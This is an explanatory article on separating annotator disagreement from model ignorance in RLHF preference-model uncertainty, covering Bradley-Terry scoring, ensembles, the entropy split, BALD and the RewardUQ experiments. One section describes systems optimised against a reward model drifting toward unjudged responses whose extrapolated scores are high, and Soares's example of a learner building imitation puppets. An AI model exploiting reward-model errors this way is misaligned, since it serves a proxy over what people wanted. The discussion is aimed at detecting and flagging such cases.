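# Separating annotator disagreement from model ignorance in preference-model uncertainty

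## Preference models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A preference model is a statistical model, today usually a large neural network, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two options people prefer. Developers also call it a reward model, because its scores serve as the reward when they train a second system, such as a chatbot, by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a higher reward). The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference model stands in for people, who could not judge every attempt the second system makes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

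Given two options, a preference model estimates the probability that people would choose one over the other. A probability of 0.5 is hard to interpret because it can arise in two ways. The people whose judgments the model predicts may be evenly divided, or the training data may contain nothing relevant to the pair, leaving the model no basis for favouring either option.

The annotator pool is the population of people whose judgments the labels sample. Annotator disagreement is a lasting difference between people in that pool about which option is better. Model ignorance is the model's lack of knowledge about how the pool's judgments are distributed, and suitable labels would reduce it. Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next label that would remain for someone who knew the pool's label distribution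 exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that distribution, and is the formal name for model ignorance.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), which concerns language models used as judges, arranges the same ideas in three levels. The bottom level is each annotator's probability of giving each label. The middle level is the pool's label distribution, which is the weighted average of those probabilities. The top level is a belief about that distribution, since nobody observes it directly. The paper states that "disagreement is not error", so a model that predicts 0.5 for an evenly split pool has made no mistake.

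Aleatoric uncertainty covers more than disagreement between annotators. Suppose half the annotators in one pool always choose A and the other half always choose B, while every annotator in a second pool finds the choice so close that they pick at random. Both pools have a 50–50 distribution and the same aleatoric uncertainty, but only the first has lasting disagreement.

### From comparisons to scores

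Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) carefully collected comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts that people had sent to chatbots, had two different language models answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to compare the answers independently. Annotators either rated the pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or said that neither answer was valid, and they explained their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 comparisons.

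Wang and colleagues then cleaned the labels in a way that removed a lot of disagreement. For each comparison, they kept the three labels that agreed best. They dropped the comparison if even those three lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. They averaged the remaining labels and left out of training any comparison whose average rounded to a tie. This makes sense if the goal is clean labels, but a model trained on them learns from data in which annotators agree more than they actually did.

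Agreement statistics give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, giving more weight to larger differences, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset cleaned the same way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs with three to five annotations each. Selecting labels for agreement probably accounts for much of that gap.

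Many preference datasets don't collect several opinions on each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one in which most comparisons had a single labeller. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, which has four labels for every pair from a pool of 227 annotators, and randomly discarded three of the four to imitate typical RLHF data.

To turn such labels into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a score and that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

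P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here "A ≻ B" means that a person prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives about 0.73, and a margin of 2.94 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because the probability depends only on the margin, adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction.

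Training consists of adjusting the network's parameters, written θ, until its probabilities fit the labels. In the form that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives for n labelled comparisons, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln σ(r(yᵢ⁺) − r(yᵢ⁻))

where yᵢ⁺ is the option the annotator chose in comparison i, yᵢ⁻ is the option the annotator rejected, and r is the score under the parameters θ. A prediction of 0.95 for the chosen option costs 0.05. The same prediction for the rejected option costs 3.00, so confident errors are expensive.

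If many annotators compare the same pair and a share q of them choose A, this loss is lowest on that pair when σ(margin) equals q, so an even split pushes the margin to zero. A network with no relevant training data can also give two options nearly equal scores, so a margin near zero could reflect either annotator disagreement or the model's lack of data.

Annotators also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however large the margin is. This assumption adds individual noise to the aleatoric uncertainty without implying that annotators disagree with each other.

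### The posterior and the ensemble

A trained network has one setting of θ, but many other settings might fit the same labels about as well. These settings give similar predictions on pairs like those in the training data. Their predictions can differ on other pairs, and the differences suggest what the data did not determine.

Bayesian statistics makes this precise. It starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over θ before any data, and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the observed labels D:

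p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The posterior is the distribution of belief over the parameters after seeing the data. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the posterior narrows as data accumulate, and that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. They add that the posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks.

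The usual substitute is an ensemble. Several models are trained on the same task, and their differences are used in place of the spread of a posterior. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a sample drawn with replacement from the collected comparisons. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used Bradley-Terry models initialized with different random values, and found that this alone produced diverse reward functions. To save computing, many developers now share one large pretrained network among all members and train only a small output layer for each.

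An ensemble of neural networks is a rough substitute for the posterior. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that limited compute usually restricts an ensemble to between five and ten members, so it tends to miss the less probable regions of the posterior.

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a preference model's scores. Two ensemble members whose scores differ by a constant of ten predict exactly the same choices, even though their raw scores look far apart. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's scores before averaging, and the ensembles in *RewardUQ* use a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Measures based on predicted probabilities avoid the problem because those probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores.

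### The entropy split

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a choice between two options, where p is the probability of one of them, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, drops to about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95, and is 0 when p is 0 or 1.

The entropy split divides the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

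H(y | x, D) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x, D)

In this equation, x is the pair of options, y is the label a person would give, D is the training data, and E is the average over parameter settings θ drawn from the posterior. The left side is total entropy. The first term on the right is expected entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains under each parameter setting, averaged over the settings. Practitioners read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which practitioners read as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the parameters.

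For an ensemble of M members, let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to A, and let p̄ be the plain average of the M probabilities. Then

mutual information ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The same number equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the members' predictions from p̄. It is zero when all members agree and positive otherwise. To compute p̄, we must average the members' probabilities rather than their margins. If one member has a margin of 2.94 and another a margin of 0, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, which average to 0.725. Averaging the margins first would give 0.81, and the equation would no longer hold.

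Two example ensembles show what separating the two kinds of uncertainty adds. In one, every member gives A a probability of 0.5. In the other, half the members give A a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05.

| Members' predictions | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | about 0.29 bits | about 0.71 bits |

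Neither the averaged prediction nor the total entropy distinguishes the two cases. On the standard reading, the members that all predict 0.5 have learned that the annotator pool is evenly split. The members at 0.95 and 0.05 predict strong majorities on opposite sides, so the data cannot have determined how the pool is split, and more labels should help.

That reading depends on the members' predictions being well founded. If every member predicts 0.5 because it lacks data, the mutual information is also zero. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that the split is a "modeling convention" rather than a property of the data, since the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the kind of model and its inputs. A model that receives only the two options has to treat differences between annotators as noise, but if it also receives each annotator's identity, it can learn to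 predict some of those differences.

### Where the split came from

The formula entered machine learning as a way to economise on labels. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, worked on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next. An established approach was to select the example whose label would, on average, shrink the entropy of the posterior most:

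H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | D, x, y)]

where E is now the average over the labels y that x might receive. This is awkward to compute. The parameters may be very numerous, and every combination of a candidate example and a possible label calls for a new posterior. Houlsby and colleagues observed that the quantity is the mutual information between y and θ. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could compute it from the side of the label, as total entropy minus expected entropy. For a choice between two options this takes only the entropies of single probabilities, and the current posterior serves for every candidate.

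Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The disagreement is between parameter settings, not between people, and BALD tends not to select examples with noisy labels. They contrasted it with maximum entropy sampling, which uses only total entropy and, in classification, can repeatedly select noisy examples from which there is little left to learn.

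The same paper extends the method to pairwise preferences. Its preference model adds normally distributed noise to the hidden value of each option, so the cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two curves have much the same shape, and the entropy split applies to either.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against eight other methods on three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference datasets. BALD did best overall on the classification tasks, where the next-best method needed a median of 1.4 more labelled examples to match it. Maximum entropy sampling did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the class boundary, but it did about as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The preference datasets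 came from regression problems, with numerical targets converted into comparisons. The experiments therefore support using mutual information to choose what to label, including where labels are noisy, but they did not involve a pool of people with different values.

Houlsby and colleagues called the two terms observation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) later called them aleatoric and epistemic, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. In one demonstration, they drew 750 points, mostly from three clusters, and varied the noise by location. The epistemic term rose in the gaps between clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not reveal those gaps. They also found that the split depends on how the posterior is approximated. Their preferred approximation produced a split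 close to that of a slow, highly accurate sampling method, but other versions of it did not.

Wimmer and colleagues remark that the purpose of this quantity changed over time. Houlsby and colleagues used it to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later users took it as a measure of uncertainty about the prediction. The later use is more demanding. Active learning only needs to rank candidates so that people label the most informative ones first, but a system that must decide whether to rely on a prediction has to compare the quantity with a threshold, so the value itself must be meaningful.

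### Why unjudged options need a flag

Flagging a comparison means marking that the model's verdict on it should not be trusted without human input. Flagging is most needed when a comparison includes an unjudged option, which is one that no human has compared with any other and that is unlike the options people have compared.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a deliberately extreme example in which the training data rate real cases of happy people highly and real cases of pointless suffering poorly. A simple rule that fits all the data is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system following that rule might build animatronic puppets that imitate happy people. The trainers never labelled such puppets as worthless because the point seemed too obvious to include. Soares concludes that a safe system of this kind must identify features that may matter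 but on which it has no training data, and ask its operators about them. He also warns that the system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before asking whether brains are necessary.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. It retells a parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can recognise that its data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification. They note that a Bayesian method could do so if its model included the right variables, but they think this is hard to arrange in practice.

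Instead of asking, an agent can act cautiously. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. When the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it chooses a plan that avoids risk.

RLHF routinely produces responses that nobody has judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the harder developers optimise a system against a preference model, the more often the system may produce responses unlike the ones people labelled. The preference model's scores for these responses are extrapolations, and optimisation selects for whichever extrapolations happen to be high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that uncertain preferences should trigger conservative behaviour or human review in safety-critical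 settings. In its example, a model that proposes a new route for network traffic but is uncertain whether the operator would approve should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation before acting.

A flag based on total entropy would mark a well-studied controversy as readily as an option nobody has considered, but the two call for different responses. One more label changes little in the controversy, and someone has to decide what the system should do when people disagree. For the unconsidered option, the model lacks human judgments.

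There are four positions on whether a preference model's developers can use the entropy split to distinguish annotator disagreement from model ignorance. The argument that they can, set out in *RewardUQ*, is that if one fixed reward function generated all the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, the formula's randomness accounts for all the aleatoric uncertainty and any spread among reward models is epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic of the split but argue that mutual information does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. A third position is that no single reward function generated the labels when people hold different values, and *Diverging Preferences* found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. The fourth is that the problem lies in the data, because no measure can separate disagreement from ignorance when each comparison has only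 one anonymous label.

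## The case that the entropy split is valid for Bradley-Terry models

The defence of the split depends on where randomness can enter a preference label. *RewardUQ* treats each label as a Bernoulli draw, or one toss of a biased coin, with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)) of choosing A. This assumes that the label is noisy, so that even someone who knew r perfectly could not predict every label. It also assumes that r is deterministic, giving each option the same score for every label. All the randomness is then in the coin toss. If several reward functions remain plausible after training, only a shortage of data can explain the differences between them, so *RewardUQ* concludes that uncertainty about the reward is purely epistemic.

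Under these assumptions expected entropy measures the noise of the coin toss, and mutual information measures ignorance of the coin's bias. *RewardUQ* points out that variance divides in the same way. If y is 1 when a person chooses A and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that a candidate reward function gives to A, then

Var(y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where the average and the variance on the right run over the posterior. For an ensemble in which half the members predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, this gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. Both versions of the split attribute most of that ensemble's uncertainty to ignorance.

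The conclusion depends on the reward r being noise-free. Some developers add Gaussian noise to the reward, which gives it its own aleatoric uncertainty.

### What the assumptions require

Annotators can disagree even when the reward function is fixed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each option has a fixed reward and each annotator has a personal bias towards or against it. An annotator prefers A when the reward margin exceeds the difference between that annotator's biases about the two options. If those differences follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the share who prefer A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). If they follow a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead.

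On this reading, r describes the pool rather than any one person, and disagreement between annotators is part of the randomness in each label. This supports the split, because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to include disagreement. But it requires the same distribution of biases to hold for every pair, which may not be true of a pool with mixed values.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the formula for the labels and the prior are both well specified. For a preference model, this means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the annotator pool's choices and that the prior reasonably describes belief before any labels arrive.

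*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows what the two terms estimate if unlimited data would make the posterior settle on a single parameter setting. Expected entropy is then the model's best current estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information is its best estimate of the entropy that the data would remove, where "best" means having the lowest expected squared error under the model's current posterior. If the model is also well specified, the remaining entropy is that of the pool's true label distribution, so expected entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty in the sense that a defender of the split needs.

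Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that these are estimates and can be very inaccurate. They used models that allow exact Bayesian calculation and are certain to recover the truth with enough data, and compared mutual information with the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring. The two could match poorly when the models had few observations, and the match improved as the number rose towards 1,000. Since nothing was wrong with the models, the error came entirely from having too little data. This is a problem for a measure of ignorance, because ignorance is greatest when data are scarce.

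Developers also have to approximate the posterior, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* gives some support for using an ensemble to do so. It proves that if each member trains on a randomly reweighted copy of the data and the model is well specified, the ensemble's mutual information approaches the exact Bayesian value as the data grow. In a demonstration with logistic regression, 100 models trained this way gave almost the same epistemic uncertainty as sampling from the true posterior. This setting is close to Bradley-Terry training, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

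Most ensembles skip the reweighting and vary only the initial weights and the order of the data. In the neural-network experiments of *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, this randomness accounted for most of the measured epistemic uncertainty, which may explain why ordinary ensembles work as well as they do. Those experiments used standard classification tasks, not human preferences.

### The split applied to votes

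The case for the entropy split is easiest to see when people vote on a single pair, A and B. Let p be the share of the pool that prefers A, and suppose each vote comes from a randomly chosen member of the pool. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a votes for A and b votes for B, the posterior over p is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters a + 1 and b + 1.

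Call the sum of these parameters the total evidence, n = a + b + 2. It consists of the votes plus two, because the uniform prior has the same weight as one vote on each side. The averaged prediction is m = (a + 1)/n, and the total entropy is H(m). *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* gives a formula for expected entropy with any number of possible labels. With two labels it becomes

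E[H(p)] = ψ(n + 1) − m ψ(a + 2) − (1 − m) ψ(b + 2)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers it is easy to use, because ψ(k + 1) − ψ(k) = 1/k. The formula gives its answer in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With no votes, it reduces to ψ(3) − ψ(2) = 1/2 nat, or 0.72 bits. Mutual information is the total entropy minus this quantity, and *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) gives an equivalent formula for it.

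| Votes for A and B | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy, read as aleatoric | Mutual information, read as epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

A pair with no votes and a pair with five votes each way have the same total entropy, because total entropy depends only on the averaged prediction, which is 0.5 for both. Mutual information is almost five times as high for the pair with no votes, but nearly the same for the evenly divided pair as for the pair with unanimous votes, although the total entropies of those two are far apart. With 50 votes each way, mutual information drops to 0.007 bits and expected entropy rises to 0.99, so the split attributes nearly all the remaining uncertainty to annotator disagreement.

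The 0.72 bits in the first row are the average entropy of the possible pools under the uniform prior. They are not evidence of disagreement, since nobody has voted. A different prior would give a different figure. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the epistemic part tends to grow as both Beta parameters approach zero, and that the aleatoric part tends to grow as they increase. For example, a Beta prior with both parameters equal to 0.1 puts most of its weight on pools that are close to unanimous. With no votes, it gives an epistemic part of 0.81 bits and an aleatoric part of 0.19. After five votes each way, its epistemic part is 0.07 bits, compared with 0.06 under the uniform prior. A defender can therefore say that the split becomes reliable once there are some votes, but has to admit that without any, the prior alone determines the result.

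### Why mutual information tracks the amount of evidence

The similar values for evenly divided and unanimous votes are no coincidence. Near its mean m, the entropy curve bends downwards, and its second derivative there is −1/(m(1 − m)) when we measure entropy in nats. Expanding H(p) to second order around m and averaging over the posterior gives

E[H(p)] ≈ H(m) − Var(p) / (2m(1 − m))

The first-order term disappears because deviations from the mean average to zero. Subtracting both sides from H(m) gives

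mutual information ≈ Var(p) / (2m(1 − m))

The variance of a Beta distribution is m(1 − m)/(n + 1). The factor m(1 − m) cancels, which leaves 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 1/(2n) nats (0.72/n bits) when n is large.

For ten votes, n is 12 and the approximation gives 0.060 bits. The exact value is 0.058 bits if the votes split evenly and 0.051 if they are unanimous. For unanimous votes, the exact value stays about 15% below the approximation however many votes there are, so the division of the votes matters slightly. With no votes, the approximation gives 0.36 bits instead of 0.28.

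*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves a more general result. For a well-specified model trained on n observations, the leading term of the mutual information is

(1/(2n)) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

where pₖ is the true probability of label k and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of the model's estimate of it. For votes on a single pair, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both labels, so the sum equals (1 − p) + p = 1 and the expression is again 1/(2n).

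Mutual information has the properties a defender of the split wants in a measure of ignorance. It falls at a predictable rate as people supply more labels, and it hardly depends on whether those people agree, so a long-running controversy gets a low value if many people have voted on it. Each value also corresponds to an amount of evidence, which a system needs if it is to compare mutual information with a meaningful threshold. A threshold of 0.014 bits, for example, corresponds to total evidence of about 50 votes.

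A real preference model seldom has many votes on the pair in question. It estimates the reward margin from labels on other pairs, and the cancellation is then no longer guaranteed. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so a small uncertainty in the margin produces a variance in p of about [p(1 − p)]² Var(margin). Substituting this into the formula above gives

mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(margin)

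A contested pair can have higher mutual information than a lopsided one even when both have the same margin variance. If the model predicts 0.5 for one pair and 0.95 for the other, the mutual information is about five times as high for the first. This doesn't happen with direct votes, because a lopsided vote leaves the margin less certain. Ten votes to none, for example, show that the margin is large but not how large. In a network that shares its parameters across millions of pairs, the margin variance depends on how the pair relates to the rest of the training data, so a lopsided pair won't necessarily have enough extra variance to offset the difference.

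If mutual information tracks evidence, it should also help developers choose which comparisons people label. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) assumes, like *RewardUQ*, that one hidden reward function generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. It computes mutual information from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The method needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and about 68% fewer on news summaries.

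Those savings are not due to mutual information alone. Melo and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving had earlier tried selecting preference labels only by mutual information and did no better than random selection. They argue that retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so people have to label comparisons in large batches, and ranking by mutual information fills a batch with near-duplicates. Their method adds a term, computed without the preference labels, that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. The results show that mutual information can be useful as part of a selection rule for Bradley-Terry models. They don't show that its value separates ignorance from disagreement, because Melo and colleagues judged the method by how well the resulting model predicted labels.

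### Uncertainty about scores and uncertainty about margins

Many uncertainty-aware preference models measure how much the ensemble members' scores for a single option vary, instead of computing mutual information. This measure can be badly misleading even when every assumption of the defence holds, because comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the constant can differ for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. Training therefore does not push the ensemble members toward the same constant.

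Suppose that one member scores two responses at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 0 and −1. Both members have a margin of 1 and predict a probability of 0.73, so the mutual information is zero. Yet the standard deviation of the scores is about 7 for each response. Anyone who looked only at these scores would conclude that the ensemble knew almost nothing about the pair. The variance of the margin shows why:

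Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

When a member adds a constant to both scores, all three terms on the right increase, but the changes cancel exactly, so the variance of the margin and the mutual information stay the same.

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured the size of the effect. They trained ten reward models under identical conditions and ran them on the four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected response. The models scored each response on a scale from 1 to 20. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the variance across the ten models of both the accepted response's score and the margin between the two responses' scores.

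| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of one score | Mean variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On the reasoning prompts, the ten models gave quite different scores but almost identical margins. Which prompts look most uncertain also depends on the measure, because the chat prompts have the lowest variance in single scores but the highest in margins. A developer who sent the prompts with the most variable scores to human reviewers would therefore tend to start with the safety prompts, even though the models' preferences between responses varied most on the chat prompts.

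The variance of single scores can still have practical uses. When Banerjee and colleagues divided each reward by its variance while training a seven-billion-parameter language model, training was at most a quarter as likely to leave the model worse than before. This is evidence that the method makes training more cautious, but it doesn't show how much of the variance reflects ignorance of people's preferences.

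A developer can also constrain the constant during training. *RewardUQ* does this with a penalty, which it describes as a crucial step that developers often overlook. But its search for the best training settings turned the penalty off for three of the ten base models used with one type of ensemble, so the constant could drift in those ensembles.

### The *RewardUQ* experiments

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for Bradley-Terry reward models so far, and it covers four of them.

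| Method | Source of the spread in scores |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of output heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of low-rank adapters, which adjust all layers of the language model at low cost |
| Dropout | 20 random masks, each of which switches off part of the input to the last layer of one fine-tuned model |
| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the weights of one linear output layer |

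The researchers, at ETH Zurich, tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons labeled by an AI system rather than by people. They also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench. They built the reward models on Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions of up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran those only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

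Each method produces a score for an option and an interval around it, whose width is proportional to the standard deviation of that option's score. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two options do not overlap. If w is the share of pairs on which the model ranks the preferred option higher, CT the share on which it is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong, the main ranking score is

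CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model with w = 0.8, CT = 0.5 and CF = 0.05 would score about 0.46. The score rewards confidence when a model is right, penalises confidence when it is wrong, and gives some extra credit for overall accuracy.

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It groups predictions by probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of labels that agree. It penalizes the upper and lower probability bounds only when the observed share falls outside them.

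None of the four methods was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of output heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With an ordinary language model, they did worse than the methods that adjust it. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was mostly reasonable, with average errors typically below 0.10 for the predictions and below 0.04 for the bounds, but the error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of output heads at 32 billion parameters.

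These results help a developer choose an uncertainty method, but they barely test the validity argument. *RewardUQ* never computes mutual information in its experiments, and RewardBench labels one response to each prompt as preferred without recording how a group of people would divide. The ranking score doesn't distinguish disagreement from ignorance. A model that correctly predicts an even split between annotators gives the two responses equal scores with narrow intervals, while a model without relevant training data may give them wide intervals. Both predictions count as unconfident because the intervals overlap in each case. The calibration measure for the bounds doesn't separate the two cases either, because it would never penalize bounds of 0 and 1. To test the split directly, researchers would need many independent labels on each pair. They could then check whether expected entropy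 follows the measured disagreement and whether mutual information follows the model's error in predicting it.

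## The case that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance

The defence of the entropy split depends on the model being well specified. Wimmer and colleagues argue that even with a well-specified model, mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. It reflects how strongly the candidate predictions conflict, and they can conflict little even when the model has very little information.

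### What a measure of ignorance should do

Let p again be the share of the pool that prefers A. A model's belief about p is a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1, and a measure of ignorance reduces that distribution to one number. Wimmer and colleagues set out the properties this number should have.

| Belief about p | What they require of the measure | What mutual information does |
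|---|---|---|
| All on one value | It is zero | It is zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | It takes its highest value | It is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1 bit |
| More spread out around the same mean | It rises, or at least does not fall | It rises |
| Moved along the scale with its shape unchanged | It stays the same | It changes |

The main objection to mutual information concerns how it treats the uniform belief, which statisticians often use to represent complete ignorance. A second belief gives p = 0 and p = 1 an equal chance and rules out everything in between. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5 and therefore a total entropy of 1 bit. Under the 0-or-1 belief, every candidate pool is unanimous and has no entropy of its own, so the whole bit counts as mutual information. Under the uniform belief, most candidate pools are divided, and expected entropy accounts for 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28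 bits of mutual information. Someone who holds the 0-or-1 belief knows more, because they have excluded every divided pool, yet their mutual information is more than three times as high.

Moving a belief along the scale without changing its width has a smaller effect. If p is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, mutual information is 0.039 bits. Wimmer and colleagues move this belief to between 0.45 and 0.85 and report 0.08 bits, although integrating the entropy directly gives 0.043. The effect is clearer if the belief is moved to between 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.068 bits.

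Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates the requirement about spreading, which is wrong under their own definition. Entropy is a concave function of p, so spreading a belief around the same mean lowers expected entropy and leaves total entropy unchanged. Mutual information must therefore rise. In their example, it rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits even though the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5.

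The correction weakens the main complaint too, because the requirement about spreading conflicts with the one about the uniform belief. Suppose we draw p from the uniform belief and replace it with the result of a single vote, 1 for A or 0 for B. The vote equals p on average, so the replacement spreads the uniform belief into the 0-or-1 belief without changing its mean. Any measure that always rises with spread must therefore rank the 0-or-1 belief above the uniform one. If the measure only has to avoid falling, the uniform belief can at best tie with the 0-or-1 belief.

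Which of the two beliefs reflects more ignorance depends on how many labels are considered. Under the 0-or-1 belief, a single vote reveals p and yields 1 bit, so further votes add nothing. Under the uniform belief, one vote yields only 0.28 bits of information about p, but ten votes yield 1.23 bits and further votes would add more. Wimmer and colleagues are right that mutual information doesn't measure everything the model has yet to learn, because it measures only the information expected from the next label.

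### Why the aleatoric estimate depends on ignorance

Expected entropy is an average over the model's belief, so it changes when the belief changes, even if the pool stays the same. Under the uniform belief, the pool's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so the average of 0.72 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on it. A developer who had polled thousands of pairs and found their vote shares evenly spread between 0 and 1 could also report an average of 0.72, but that figure would summarise real disagreement.

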